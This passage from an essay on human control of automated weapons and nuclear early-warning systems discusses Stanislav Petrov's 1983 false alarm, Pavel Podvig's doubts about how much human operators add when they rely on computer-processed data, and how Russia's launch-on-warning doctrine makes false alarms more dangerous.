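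People who favour more autonomy tend to cite operators' mistakes. At United Nations talks in 2018, the United States argued that automated targeting could reduce harm to civilians by making attacks more accurate. That may be true, but the right way to test it would be to compare human and machine error rates. A list of soldiers' errors is not enough, just as the 94% of road crashes attributed to drivers could not be used to predict how well Waymo's cars would drive.

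Petrov's story is a single case, chosen because he got it right, so it cannot show how often other officers in his position would do the same. Petrov thought his colleagues, professional soldiers taught to obey orders, would have reported an attack. If he was right, the safeguard depended on one unusual man being on duty, which is a poor basis for a general rule about human control.

Podvig objects on more practical grounds. He accepts that keeping people in the loop is vital but thinks their role is easily overestimated, because they act on information that computers have already processed. In 1980 the officers could telephone NORAD and ask whether its sensors had detected anything. If a complex algorithm had produced the warning, the officer who answered might not know how. Podvig thinks the design of the command network and the assumptions behind it matter more than the age of the technology.

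In 1983 Soviet leaders would probably have waited for explosions before retaliating, which is the main reason to think that Petrov's judgment that the alarm was false did not prevent a war. That may be changing. Russia's published nuclear doctrine of 2020 allows a nuclear response to reliable data on a missile launch against its territory, and a 2024 revision extended this to a massive launch of aircraft and other weapons. Podvig doubts that these statements necessarily describe how the forces would operate, but he has no doubt that actually adopting launch on warning would make false alarms more dangerous. If leaders no longer waited for explosions, the same judgment by a duty officer would be much more likely to prevent a war.
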